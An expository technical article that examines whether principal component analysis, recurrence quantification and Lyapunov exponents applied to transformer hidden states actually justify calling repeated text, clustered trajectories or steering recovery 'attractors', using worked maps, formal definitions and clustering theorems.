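# Testing attractor claims about neural network hidden states with principal component analysis, recurrence quantification and Lyapunov exponents

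## Hidden states, trajectories and the three measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers record these lists while a model runs, put them in order and treat the result as the path of a moving point. They describe this path with tools from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time under a rule. The tools covered here are principal component analysis (PCA), recurrence quantification analysis (RQA) and Lyapunov exponents. Some researchers who use them conclude that the model has an attractor, roughly a set of states that nearby states move toward. Whether that conclusion holds depends first on what the recorded numbers are and how the researchers ordered them.

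### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this architecture's computation step by step. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, in a table that holds one for every vocabulary entry. The embeddings, one per token position in the text, then pass through a stack of layers.

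Each layer has two parts. The attention block computes, for a given position, a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. It then forms a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at those positions. It cannot look ahead. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position without regard to the others. Neither block replaces the vector it works on; each adds its output to it. If *x* is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer computes

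x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ to the next layer. Modern models also rescale the vector before each block reads it, but the rescaled copy goes only into the block, and the running sum keeps its own size.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original embedding plus the output of every block so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

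From here on, a hidden state means the vector that the network holds for one token at one layer. Its size depends on the model. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and each of its hidden states has 1,536 numbers. The configuration file for a derivative of this model lists 28 layers (Nessii013, *MiniMath-R1-1.5B / config.json*). If the model writes 1,000 tokens, saving every layer therefore gives 28,000 hidden states, or about 43 million numbers. Saving only the last layer gives 1,000 hidden states, each a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions. Connected in the order the model wrote the tokens, these points form a trajectory of hidden states.

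### Writing one token at a time

A model produces text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a simple program picks one token according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the text with that token added to the end. The cycle repeats until the model emits an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. In ordinary use, the chosen token is the only output of one cycle that becomes input to the next. Software usually stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.

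The rule for picking the token matters a great deal to anyone looking for an attractor. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation, apart from small rounding differences between runs on real hardware. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is, by dividing every score by a number *T* before the softmax:

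pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, 88% and 12% at T = 0.5, and 62% and 38% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, and researchers write T = 0 for greedy decoding.

A higher temperature broadens the choice of next token at each step. Each choice also changes the text on which the next one depends, and *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports that over many steps this feedback reorganizes the long-run output instead of just adding disorder. A finding about hidden states under greedy decoding may therefore fail under sampling. Jaca and colleagues ran their main experiments at T = 0. When they sampled at T = 0.6, the geometric regularity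 they had found in the last layer broke down, while the first layer changed little.

### Two ways to line up the same hidden states

Suppose a model answers a prompt with the three tokens "The", "cat" and "slept", and suppose it has only three layers. The recording is then a grid of nine hidden states:

| | "The" | "cat" | "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | h(The, 3) | h(cat, 3) | h(slept, 3) |
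| Layer 2 | h(The, 2) | h(cat, 2) | h(slept, 2) |
| Layer 1 | h(The, 1) | h(cat, 1) | h(slept, 1) |

A layer trajectory follows one token up a column, such as h(cat, 1), h(cat, 2), h(cat, 3). A token trajectory follows one layer along a row, such as h(The, 3), h(cat, 3), h(slept, 3). Jaca and colleagues call these "vertical" and "horizontal". Both are lists of equal-sized vectors, so any of the three tools can be applied to either, but a step in a layer trajectory is a move to the next layer, while a step in a token trajectory is a move to the next token.

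In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied layer trajectories in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers. In each layer, they recorded the hidden state of a text's last token before the attention block and before the MLP, which gave 64 hidden states of 4,096 numbers per text. A layer trajectory in this model therefore has at most 64 points, however long the text, and each layer has its own weights. They also found that most of the individual numbers in the residual stream correlate strongly from one recording point to the next, above 0.8 even in the early layers. Some of this continuity comes from the architecture. Every block adds to what is already in the stream, so neighbouring points resemble each other whenever the addition is small, whether or not there is an attractor.

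A token trajectory can run to thousands of steps, and the same weights apply at every one. As the grid shows, the third layer computes h(slept, 3) from h(The, 2), h(cat, 2) and h(slept, 2). It does not use h(cat, 3), the previous point on the trajectory, which had its whole influence through the choice of the word "slept". *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this: at the layer used for prediction, almost nothing of one step's direction carries over to the next, and each word is in effect a fresh computation from the full context. Jaca and colleagues likewise conclude that a single hidden-state vector does not adequately describe the model's state, and they average or compare over windows of 16 tokens when they estimate how fast trajectories separate. Drawing the trajectory as a moving point is therefore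 a convenience, since the model may have computed each vector from much else besides the previous one.

### Shape, return and the growth of small differences

PCA describes the trajectory's shape by finding the perpendicular directions along which the recorded vectors spread out most, so that the first two or three can be plotted in place of thousands of dimensions. RQA measures how the trajectory returns to earlier states. It marks every pair of moments at which the states are nearly the same and computes statistics from the lines that these marks form. A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average rate, per step, at which two almost identical states move apart or together.

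Researchers have applied all three measures to language models, each time choosing what to count as the state. *Chaos in reason* estimates Lyapunov exponents from pairs of runs that began with almost the same prompt embeddings. *Is my model "mind blurting"?* (2026) uses one hidden state per generated token as the trajectory, and applies recurrence statistics to 3,600 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill to gauge repetition and stalling. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also uses recurrences, defined as returns to within a set distance of an earlier state, but its state is the list of logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Two texts could be close by that measure and further apart in their hidden states, because the probabilities keep only part of what the hidden states contain.

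Papers often move from a measurement to an attractor claim with little further evidence. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) plots 400 hidden-state trajectories in three PCA dimensions, where they start close together, fan out and finish in several clusters, which it identifies as "semantic attractors". The clusters show where those 400 runs were when the recording stopped, but not whether they would have stayed there. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) goes further and calculates an attractor as the average of the hidden states that a set of texts on one concept produces at a given layer. Any set of vectors has an average, even if nothing draws the vectors together, so the calculation alone cannot show attraction.

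### Why researchers speak of attractors

Some of the observations loosely described as attractors do need explaining, and the most familiar is repeated text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. All of the reasoning models looped at low temperature. A DeepSeek-distilled version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and the version with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the outputs of a larger model, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the larger model. It looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest and 13% of responses to the easiest. DeepSeek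 advises users of its R1 models to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, partly to prevent endless repetition.

Pipis and colleagues trace the loops mainly to errors in learning. When the step that would make progress is hard to learn, a model spreads its probability over many candidates, so an easy step such as restating a known fact becomes the most likely. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step every time. They also note that a model grows more confident in a repetition the longer it lasts, which is the kind of feedback one would expect near an attractor. In one case, they took a student model's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress, so the loop depended on the student model as well as the text. The percentages don't show whether a model knocked out of a loop would fall back into it.

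Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that conversations between copies of one model end in regions characteristic of that model across many topics. They call these regions "attractor-like", by analogy with the mathematical term. They also mention Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other repeatedly ended up in a "spiritual bliss" state. Each of Ko and Geiping's trajectories is a sequence of vectors of 384 numbers, one per reply, which a separate program computes from the finished text rather than from the model's hidden states.

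The observation most directly about hidden states is that they resist displacement. Engineers can alter a model's behaviour by steering, which adds a fixed vector to its hidden states as it runs, and the model usually goes on writing coherent text. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that the layers move displaced hidden states back towards regions that yield sensible output, which they call attracting basins. Fernando and Guitchounts had earlier displaced hidden states in Llama's middle layers and found that they partly returned towards their usual path. These experiments did disturb the system, but the return takes place within a single pass through the layers, on a layer trajectory, and may have nothing to do with a loop that builds up over thousands of tokens.

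Calling a behaviour an attractor means more than calling it common, because it predicts that the model will reach the behaviour from many different starts and return to it after a disturbance. Suppose a model has begun to repeat one sentence, and someone replaces the last few repetitions with a fresh sentence and lets the model continue. If the loop is an attractor and the edit was not too large, the repetition will resume, and stopping it will require changing the model or the way it picks tokens. If this particular text merely happened to lead to the loop, the edit may be enough to stop it. The same distinction applies to a conversation that has drifted into an unwanted subject, and to a hidden state under steering, where it is useful to know how large a push can be and still fade away.

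A recording of an undisturbed run doesn't show how the system responds to a disturbance or how it behaves from other starting states. The run can have a simple shape in a PCA plot and repeatedly return to its earlier states even if the system would never return after a disturbance, so neither pattern is enough to predict that it would.

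## What counts as an attractor

An attractor belongs to the rule that produces a sequence of states, not to the recorded sequence. The rule maps each state to the next, so a state must contain everything the rule uses, which a single hidden state in a transformer usually does not. In the simplest case, the rule is an autonomous map, meaning that the same function f applies at every step. Starting from x, the system moves to f(x), then to f(f(x)), and so on. A set of states is an attractor of f if f maps the set onto itself, nearby states approach the set as f is applied repeatedly, and no smaller set within it has both properties.

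### A map with two attractors

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the rule for the next state x′ is

x′ = x + 0.2(x − x³)

The map's fixed points are −1, 0 and +1, where x − x³ = 0 and the state stops moving. Each alone is an invariant set, meaning a set that the rule maps exactly onto itself.

Only −1 and +1 are attractors, and the slope of the map shows why. Near a fixed point, one step multiplies a small displacement by roughly the slope there, and the slope of this map at x is 1.2 − 0.6x². At +1 and −1 the slope is 0.6, so a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.006 and then to 0.0036. At 0 the slope is 1.2, and the same displacement grows to 0.012 and then to 0.0144. Two starts on either side of zero therefore end up far apart:

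| Steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.244 | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Start at −0.1 | −0.100 | −0.244 | −0.544 | −0.883 | −0.988 | −1.000 |

The part of a trajectory before it settles is its transient, which here lasts 20 to 30 steps.

The basin of attraction of +1 is the set of starting states that end up there. It contains every number between 0 and √6 (about 2.45), and the basin of −1 contains every number between −√6 and 0. Just beyond √6, the map sends the state across zero. A start at 3 goes to −1.8 and then to −0.99, so it belongs to the basin of −1. A start at 4 goes to −8, then to 92.8, and keeps growing in magnitude without limit, as does every start beyond √11 (about 3.32). Just below √11, the two basins alternate in ever narrower bands. If the system is resting at +1 and something pushes it to 2, the next state is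 0.8 and the system returns to +1. If it is pushed to 3, it moves to −1 and stays there.

The word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go, and no force pulls them there. In his lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (revised in 2001), the mathematician John Milnor recalls that a group of evolutionary biologists objected strongly to the word because to them it implied a supernatural or purposeful mechanism.

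The requirement that no smaller set will do rules out, for example, the whole interval from −1 to +1. The map takes this interval onto itself, and states just outside it move closer to it. But every starting point inside it except 0 ends up at −1 or +1, so the rest of the interval is not needed. The lecture notes give a similar example and call such an interval an attracting set. In the encyclopedia article *Attractor*, Milnor (2006) reserves the word "attractor" for an attracting set that does not split into smaller ones. A region in which trajectories end up may therefore contain several attractors and the space between them.

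A region can also attract its surroundings without being invariant. Repeatedly applying the map x′ = x/2 eventually brings every outside point into the interval from −1 to +1, but each step also halves the interval, leaving only the point 0 in the limit. A box drawn around the last hundred points of a recording can also attract nearby states without being invariant.

One way to prove that an attracting set exists is to find a trapping region, a closed and bounded region that the rule maps strictly inside itself. The cubic map takes the interval from 0.5 to 1.4 to the interval from 0.575 to 1.131, and then to the one from 0.652 to 1.068. The intervals keep shrinking, and +1 is the only point in all of them. Milnor notes in the encyclopedia article that any rule close enough to the original has an attracting set close to the original one, so the conclusion holds even if the rule is known with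 small errors. The proof requires knowing what the rule does to every state in the region, and a recording of one run does not show this.

### All nearby starts, or a positive share of starts

The points −1 and +1 are attractors by any of the usual definitions. Other cases are harder to classify. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition, about twenty years after the concept entered the study of dynamical systems. Most authors required some form of stability. In the definition most useful for experiments, every trajectory that starts in some neighbourhood of the attractor (all the states within some distance of it) converges to it, and any trajectory that starts close enough stays close throughout.

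Milnor replaced the neighbourhood with the requirement that the starting states that converge to the attractor have positive measure, meaning a length, area or volume greater than zero, depending on the number of dimensions. A starting state picked at random then has some chance, however small, of converging to the attractor. He also required that no smaller closed set attract the same starting states, ignoring any set of starting states with measure zero. In the cubic map, for example, 0 never reaches −1 or +1, but it can be ignored because a single point has no length.

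Definitions of an attractor can disagree, as they do for a point moving round a circle whose angle θ follows the rule θ′ = θ + 1 − cos θ. The only fixed point is 0, and every other point moves forward. A point that starts just behind 0 approaches it slowly, while one that starts just ahead moves away, travels round the circle and then approaches 0 from behind. Every starting point converges to 0, so 0 is an attractor by Milnor's definition. It fails the stability condition, because even a tiny push forward from 0 sends the point round the whole circle.

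Milnor considered the map x′ = x² − c with c at about 1.401155. Almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to a single, infinitely intricate set, but exceptional points that end in an unstable cycle lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. Under most earlier definitions, this map has no attractor, which leaves no convenient way to describe where almost all starting points lead. Under Milnor's definition, it has exactly one, and every smooth system on a closed and bounded space has at least one.

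The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Strange attractor* notes that an attractor in Milnor's sense need not have any stability properties, and Milnor observes that one with positive measure need not attract anything outside itself. His encyclopedia article describes a system, due to Ittai Kan, with two attractors whose basins are so mixed that every region, however small, contains a positive share of each, so finite-precision measurement of a starting point cannot determine which attractor it will reach.

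The evidence needed to establish an attractor depends on the definition. If researchers start a system from many random states and a good share of them end in the same place, that is evidence for an attractor in Milnor's sense. The usual definition, unlike Milnor's, also requires the system to return after a small push.

### Points, cycles, lines and chaos

A fixed point is the simplest attractor, and a cycle is the next simplest. The map x′ = x² − 1 takes 0 to −1 and −1 back to 0. Starting from 0.1, it gives −0.99, −0.0199, −0.9996 and −0.0008, which approach this cycle. The attractor is the pair of states, since neither is invariant alone.

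Neural network researchers also use the term "line attractor". An example is a state with two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, that follows the rule x′ = x, y′ = 0.5y. Every point with y = 0 is a fixed point. A push in the y direction halves at each step, while a push in the x direction persists, so the system can store a number in x. Whether the line is an attractor depends on the definition. Any single point on it attracts only the starting points directly above and below it, which have zero area, and any segment of the line can be divided into shorter segments that each attract their own starting points. Milnor uses almost the same map, with y going to 0 in one step, as an example of an attracting line that contains no attractor.

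Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, allows a small error at every step. He defines an attractor as a set in which errors, however small, can move the system from any state to any other, but arbitrarily small errors cannot move it out of the set. The whole line is a single attractor by that definition, because tiny errors in x add up and the state can drift anywhere along it. In a real network with noise or rounding errors, the stored number would also drift.

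On a chaotic attractor, nearby states move apart even though the set as a whole attracts its surroundings. An example from Milnor's encyclopedia article describes a point in the plane by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ:

r′ = 1.5 + 0.25r + 0.5 cos θ

θ′ = 2θ

The rule maps the ring between r = 1 and r = 3 strictly inside itself, so the ring is a trapping region. When two states have the same angle but different distances, the gap between them shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. When their angles differ by 0.001 radians, the difference grows to about 1 radian, or nearly 60 degrees, after ten steps. States can therefore separate along the attractor while being drawn towards it. Lyapunov exponents measure such rates of separation.

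Chaotic attractors often have a fractal shape, with fine detail at every scale, but an attractor can be fractal or chaotic without being both. Milnor's 1985 paper gives an example of each case. The map x ↦ x² − 1.401155 has a fractal attractor on which the motion is almost periodic. Another map, which doubles an angle and halves a second coordinate, moves chaotically on an attractor that is just a circle.

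### What resembles an attractor

A dense cluster of points is weak evidence of an attractor, because points can gather for other reasons. Under the rule x′ = x, nothing moves, so four hundred starting points near 2 form a cluster near 2, and a point pushed out of it never comes back. Trajectories can also gather around a point that repels them. Milnor cites Hofbauer and Keller, who found a map of an interval for which almost every trajectory spends nearly all its time, in the long run, close to a single repelling fixed point. These trajectories leave the point slowly and keep coming back.

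The cubic map shows how slowly a system can leave a point that repels it. A start at one millionth is in the basin of +1, but each step near zero multiplies the state by only about 1.2, so the trajectory stays within 0.01 of zero for the first 50 steps. The system would appear to have settled at zero in a recording that stopped there. A start closer to zero would take even longer to leave, and the definition of an attractor doesn't limit how long a transient can last.

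Some slow regions contain no fixed point. The map x′ = x + x² has one fixed point, at 0, which attracts starts just below it and repels those above. Adding 0.0001 to the right-hand side removes the fixed point, because every step now moves the state upwards, but the steps near zero are still tiny. A trajectory needs about 310 steps to get from −0.5 to 0.5 and spends about 275 of them within 0.05 of zero. If the added term is a hundred times smaller, the passage takes ten times as long. The slow region that remains where a fixed point or cycle has vanished is often called a ghost. Milnor calls it a resonance and warns that it may be hard to tell from an actual attractor when the expected escape time is very long.

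In a random process, a state can be frequent without being an attractor. Suppose that at each step a program writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, regardless of what it wrote before. A is not invariant, because the program leaves it one time in ten without any disturbance. The program usually returns to A right after writing B, but this is not a response to having left A, because A is just as likely after another A.

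The last resemblance comes from constant input. Let the rule be h′ = 0.5h + u, where u is an external input. With u = 3, a start at 0 goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching 6. While u stays constant, 2u is a true attractor, and the state returns to it after any push. When the input stops, the state halves at each step towards 0. In the cubic map, starting at −1 and adding an input of 0.5 for three steps takes the state to −0.5, −0.075 and 0.41. When the input stops, the state continues to +1 and remains there. Both systems can stay at rest for thousands of steps, but only the cubic map keeps a trace of past input after the input stops. A claim about an attractor therefore has to specify which inputs stayed fixed, and a test that never removes the input cannot distinguish these two systems.

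### Rules that change and rules that contain chance

If the input u changes from step to step, the rule changes too, and in general no single set of states remains invariant. *Limitations of pullback attractors for processes* (Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen, 2011) therefore uses a family of sets, one for each step, where the rule at step k maps the set for step k onto the set for step k + 1. In h′ = 0.5h + u, the influence of the starting state halves at every step, so after a long run the state is close to the latest input plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The attractor is this changing value, which every trajectory approaches wherever it began.

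When a system's rule changes over time, "approaches" can mean two things. Forward attraction fixes the starting time and follows the state as time goes on. Pullback attraction fixes the time at which the state is observed and moves the starting time further and further into the past. For a rule that never changes, the two are the same, because only the number of steps between start and observation matters. For a changing rule they can differ completely, as an example from Kloeden and colleagues shows. Suppose the rule multiplies the state by 0.5 at every step before step 0, and by 2 at every step from then on. A state that starts at 1, twenty steps before step 0, shrinks to about one millionth by step 0, returns to 1 by step 20 and reaches 1,024 by step 30. The point 0 is therefore not a forward attractor, but it is a pullback attractor. If the state starts at 1 sixty steps before step 0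 instead, it is only about one billionth at step 30, and earlier starts bring it even closer to 0.

Kloeden and colleagues conclude that pullback attraction describes the system's past and not necessarily its future. Forward attraction can fail to distinguish one trajectory from another. If the two factors change places, so that the state first doubles and later halves, every trajectory that extends through all time is a forward attractor. The two notions coincide when the rate of attraction is the same at all times. Pullback attraction also requires an unlimited past, which a system that begins at a definite moment does not have.

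Freezing the rule at one moment and studying the frozen version avoids these difficulties, but it can give the wrong picture of how the system behaves as the rule changes. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (Maraldi, Dijkstra and Ghil, 2025) compares the two cases in a three-variable model of the winds at middle latitudes. With the heating fixed at its summer value, the model's behaviour was periodic. When the heating followed the seasons, the summer attractor was no longer periodic, because the chaotic winter before it had left the model in a different state each year.

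The rule can also change at random. Suppose u in h′ = 0.5h + u is a fresh random number at each step. Two runs that receive the same random numbers come together, since the difference between them halves every time. The state they approach depends on the numbers drawn, so runs of the same system with different random numbers do not come together. Mathematicians call this state a random attractor, which is a pullback attractor for one particular sequence of draws. The survey *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) adds that suitable random forcing removes the main defect of pullback attractors, which is that they may not attract forward in time. With such forcing, the probability of being more than any given distance from the attractor falls towards zero as time passes.

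Random input can also turn an attractor into a metastable state, where the system stays for a very long time before chance moves it on. Suppose the cubic map starts at +1 and a random number is added at each step. The map's own pull back towards +1 is strongest at about 0.58, where it raises the state by 0.077 in one step. Random numbers that never exceed 0.05 in size cannot overcome this pull, so the state stays near +1 for ever. But if they are drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, a run of 25 draws at or very near −0.1 would carry the state from +1 past zero. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any given stretch, but in an endless series it will happen sooner or later, and the state will then settle near −1 until a similar run brings it back. For thousands of steps, the system with the larger random numbers would hover around +1 and recover from small pushes, just as the one with the smaller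 numbers does.

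## Which sequence of hidden states is a dynamical system

Time in a transformer can be counted in two natural ways, by layers or by tokens. Either could define a dynamical system if the state contains everything the next step depends on and the same rule applies at every step. When time is counted by layers, the rule changes at every step and there are only a few steps. The rule stays fixed from token to token, but the state it acts on is a whole text rather than a hidden state.

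### Layers as time

Attention reads the vectors at earlier positions, so the state behind the tenth token's layer trajectory consists of ten vectors, its own and the nine before it. Only the first token, which has nothing before it to read, has a layer trajectory that is complete by itself. If X with subscript ℓ stands for all the vectors that enter layer ℓ, the rule is

Xℓ₊₁ = Xℓ + Fℓ(Xℓ)

F also has a subscript because each layer has its own weights. Llama 3.1 8B therefore applies 32 different rules, once each, to produce a token. An attractor depends on long-run behaviour. Forward attraction needs an unlimited future and pullback attraction an unlimited past, and a stack of layers has neither. Holding the state constant after the last layer would not solve this, because every final state would then be a fixed point and none would attract nearby states.

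Thirty-two layers can still bring nearby hidden states closer together, and the experiments in which displaced states moved back towards their usual path are evidence that they do. This contraction is a property of those layers, not of an endless process.

Many researchers nonetheless treat layers as continuous time. They start from Euler's method, which approximates a solution of a differential equation dx/dt = g(x) by taking small steps x′ = x + Δt·g(x). *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) points out that a residual layer has the same form with Δt = 1. The cubic map with attractors at −1 and +1, for example, is Euler's method for dx/dt = x − x³ with Δt = 0.2, and the equation has the same two attractors. With Δt = 1.5, however, the map's slope at both points is −2, so a displacement of 0.01 becomes about −0.02 and then about 0.04, and neither point is an attractor.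 A theorem about the differential equation therefore applies to layers only if each layer changes the state little enough, or if someone proves it again for discrete steps.

Damirchi and colleagues also order hidden states in a third way by joining the layer trajectories of successive tokens end to end. They train a classifier on the differences between neighbouring vectors to predict whether an answer is correct, and this method doesn't require a dynamical rule. At each join, a token's last-layer vector is followed by the next token's first-layer vector, which the model does not compute from it.

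### The clustering theorems

The strongest mathematical results about attraction across layers concern simplified transformers that use the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, leave out the feed-forward blocks, the normalization and all but one attention head. Each token's vector then moves according to

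dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, and V, the value matrix, transforms what it reads. If V leaves vectors unchanged, they typically grow exponentially, so the theorem first divides out the growth. Under a further condition on the attention weights, the rescaled vectors converge to the boundary of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and from almost every start they end at its corners. The original vectors still run off to infinity. The corners therefore describe the tokens' relative positions in the limit, and are not attractors for the hidden states.

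A second paper, *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), keeps every vector at length one to imitate normalization and sets all the learned matrices to the identity. Each token then moves over a sphere towards a weighted average of all the tokens. For token i, the weight on token j is proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ), so a larger β concentrates the attention on the most similar tokens. In three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position, for any β and any number of tokens.

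The configurations in which all tokens coincide form a set, and nearby configurations converge to it exponentially fast. Nothing moves within the set, so if all the tokens shift by the same small amount, they stay at the new point. As with the line attractor in the previous section, no single point of the set attracts all the configurations near it.

A value matrix V that favours one direction does single out particular points. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) models the tokens as moving in discrete steps and assumes that V is symmetric, with a single largest eigenvalue that is positive. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors along one of its special directions.) The main attractors are then the two configurations in which all tokens point the same way along the direction with the largest eigenvalue.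 In the simplest version, where every token attends equally to all the others, the proof requires a small enough step. Altafini also ran the attention weights of ALBERT, a language model that applies the same weights at every layer, leaving out the feed-forward blocks. The tokens converged to the predicted direction.

Convergence can take many more units of time than a model has layers. Geshkovski and colleagues derive an exact equation for tokens that start at right angles to one another. For two tokens with β = 0, the cosine of the angle between them at time t is tanh t, which is 0.76 at t = 1 and above 0.99 at t = 3. With β = 10, the cosine is only 0.003 at t = 32 and doesn't reach 0.5 until about t = 1,100. Larger groups of tokens often form several clusters quickly and then merge them very slowly. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens also collapse to one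 cluster when they can read only earlier positions, but reports that simulations seldom reach that state. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the stage with several clusters as metastable. The attractor in these equations is the single cluster, so the clusters that look most like the groups in a working model are transient.

The omitted parts of a transformer can also change where tokens go:

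- *Feed-forward blocks.* *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) compares the two blocks in trained models and finds regions where the feed-forward block dominates attention. It can gather tokens at several points or repel them from one.
- *Random weights.* Fedorov and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, give the value matrices random entries, as in a model before training, and prove that two tokens can then be drawn to opposite poles of the sphere.
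- *Training.* Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, train only the feed-forward part of a simplified, noisy model. The tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle ones, but they can leave the cluster near the end, where leaving reduces the model's error.

One study looked for the predicted clusters in GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions), using both trained and random weights. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. With trained weights, the tokens stayed much further apart. A clustering program found about 50 groups in each trained model, but it counted even two tokens as a group, so this is weak evidence for the clusters the theory predicts. A sharper test uses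 the interaction energy, a sum of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over pairs of tokens, which can only rise in the identity-matrix model. It rose in the random networks but fell in some layers of every trained model.

ALBERT's layers all share the same weights, so the layer could in principle be applied indefinitely. The base version applies it 12 times. When experimenters kept applying it, the token vectors spread over fewer and fewer directions, and by about the twentieth application they nearly coincided. This looks like the collapse in the theorems, but in normal use the model stops before reaching it. Training shaped the first 12 steps, and this evidence suggests that those steps are part of a transient.

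### Tokens as time

The same weights apply to every token, so for token trajectories the difficulty lies in the state. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, analyse hidden states on the assumption that

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the newest input. The equation is correct for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each step to the next and which supply most of their experiments. They say that attention models have the same structure, but a transformer computes hₜ from the whole text, x₁ to xₜ. At the embedding layer of a model such as Llama, the token "of" has the same vector in every text, whatever comes next.

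Higher layers add context to the vector, but it can hold only a limited amount of information. The model that Jaca and colleagues studied has hidden states of 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits per number. Its vocabulary has roughly 150,000 entries, so each token can carry about 17 bits and a text of 1,500 tokens almost 26,000. There are more texts of that length than possible hidden states, so some different texts must share one.

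Jaca and colleagues define the state as a sliding window of hidden-state vectors, one for each recent token, but for most purposes they follow only the newest vector. They found that distances between single vectors were noisy and correlated poorly with differences in meaning. Partly for this reason, they reject the single vector as the model's state and consider language models closer to delay systems, in which the next step depends on a stretch of the past.

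The text is a complete state, because the model can recompute every hidden state from it. But no state can recur while the text grows. A model that has written "yes" 100 times is in a different state from one that has written it 101 times. There can therefore be no fixed point or cycle, only a pattern in the recent text. Generation also usually stops at a length limit, so a long run requires keeping the state's size fixed, for example by deleting the oldest token whenever a new one is added.

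The state also depends on how the software deletes tokens. If the model recomputes everything from the last W tokens, those tokens are the full state. If it instead reuses results stored while older tokens were present, the older tokens can still affect the output after they are deleted, because each layer can pass their influence to the next. In a model with L layers, the next token can then depend on as many as L(W − 1) + 1 tokens. The arguments below assume that the model recomputes everything. Networks that feed a vector back into themselves, such as looped and soft-token models, have a different state from either case.

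### Greedy decoding on a finite set of texts

With a window of W tokens and a vocabulary of V, there are V^W possible full windows. Greedy decoding maps each window to exactly one next window, apart from rounding differences. After at most V^W steps, the model must return to an earlier window, and it then repeats the same cycle forever.

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 and a window of 2,048 tokens, so it has about 10^9,628 possible windows. If its greedy rule behaved like a randomly chosen rule, the first repeat would typically come after about 10^4,814 steps, the square root of that number. The loops that Pipis and colleagues counted appeared within single answers, so the finite number of windows can't be their cause.

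Text can also start to loop before the state repeats. A 30-token passage written 20 times fills 600 tokens, so a longer window still contains earlier text that may lead the model out of the loop. The loop is certain to continue only after the repeated passage has filled the whole window and been written once more.

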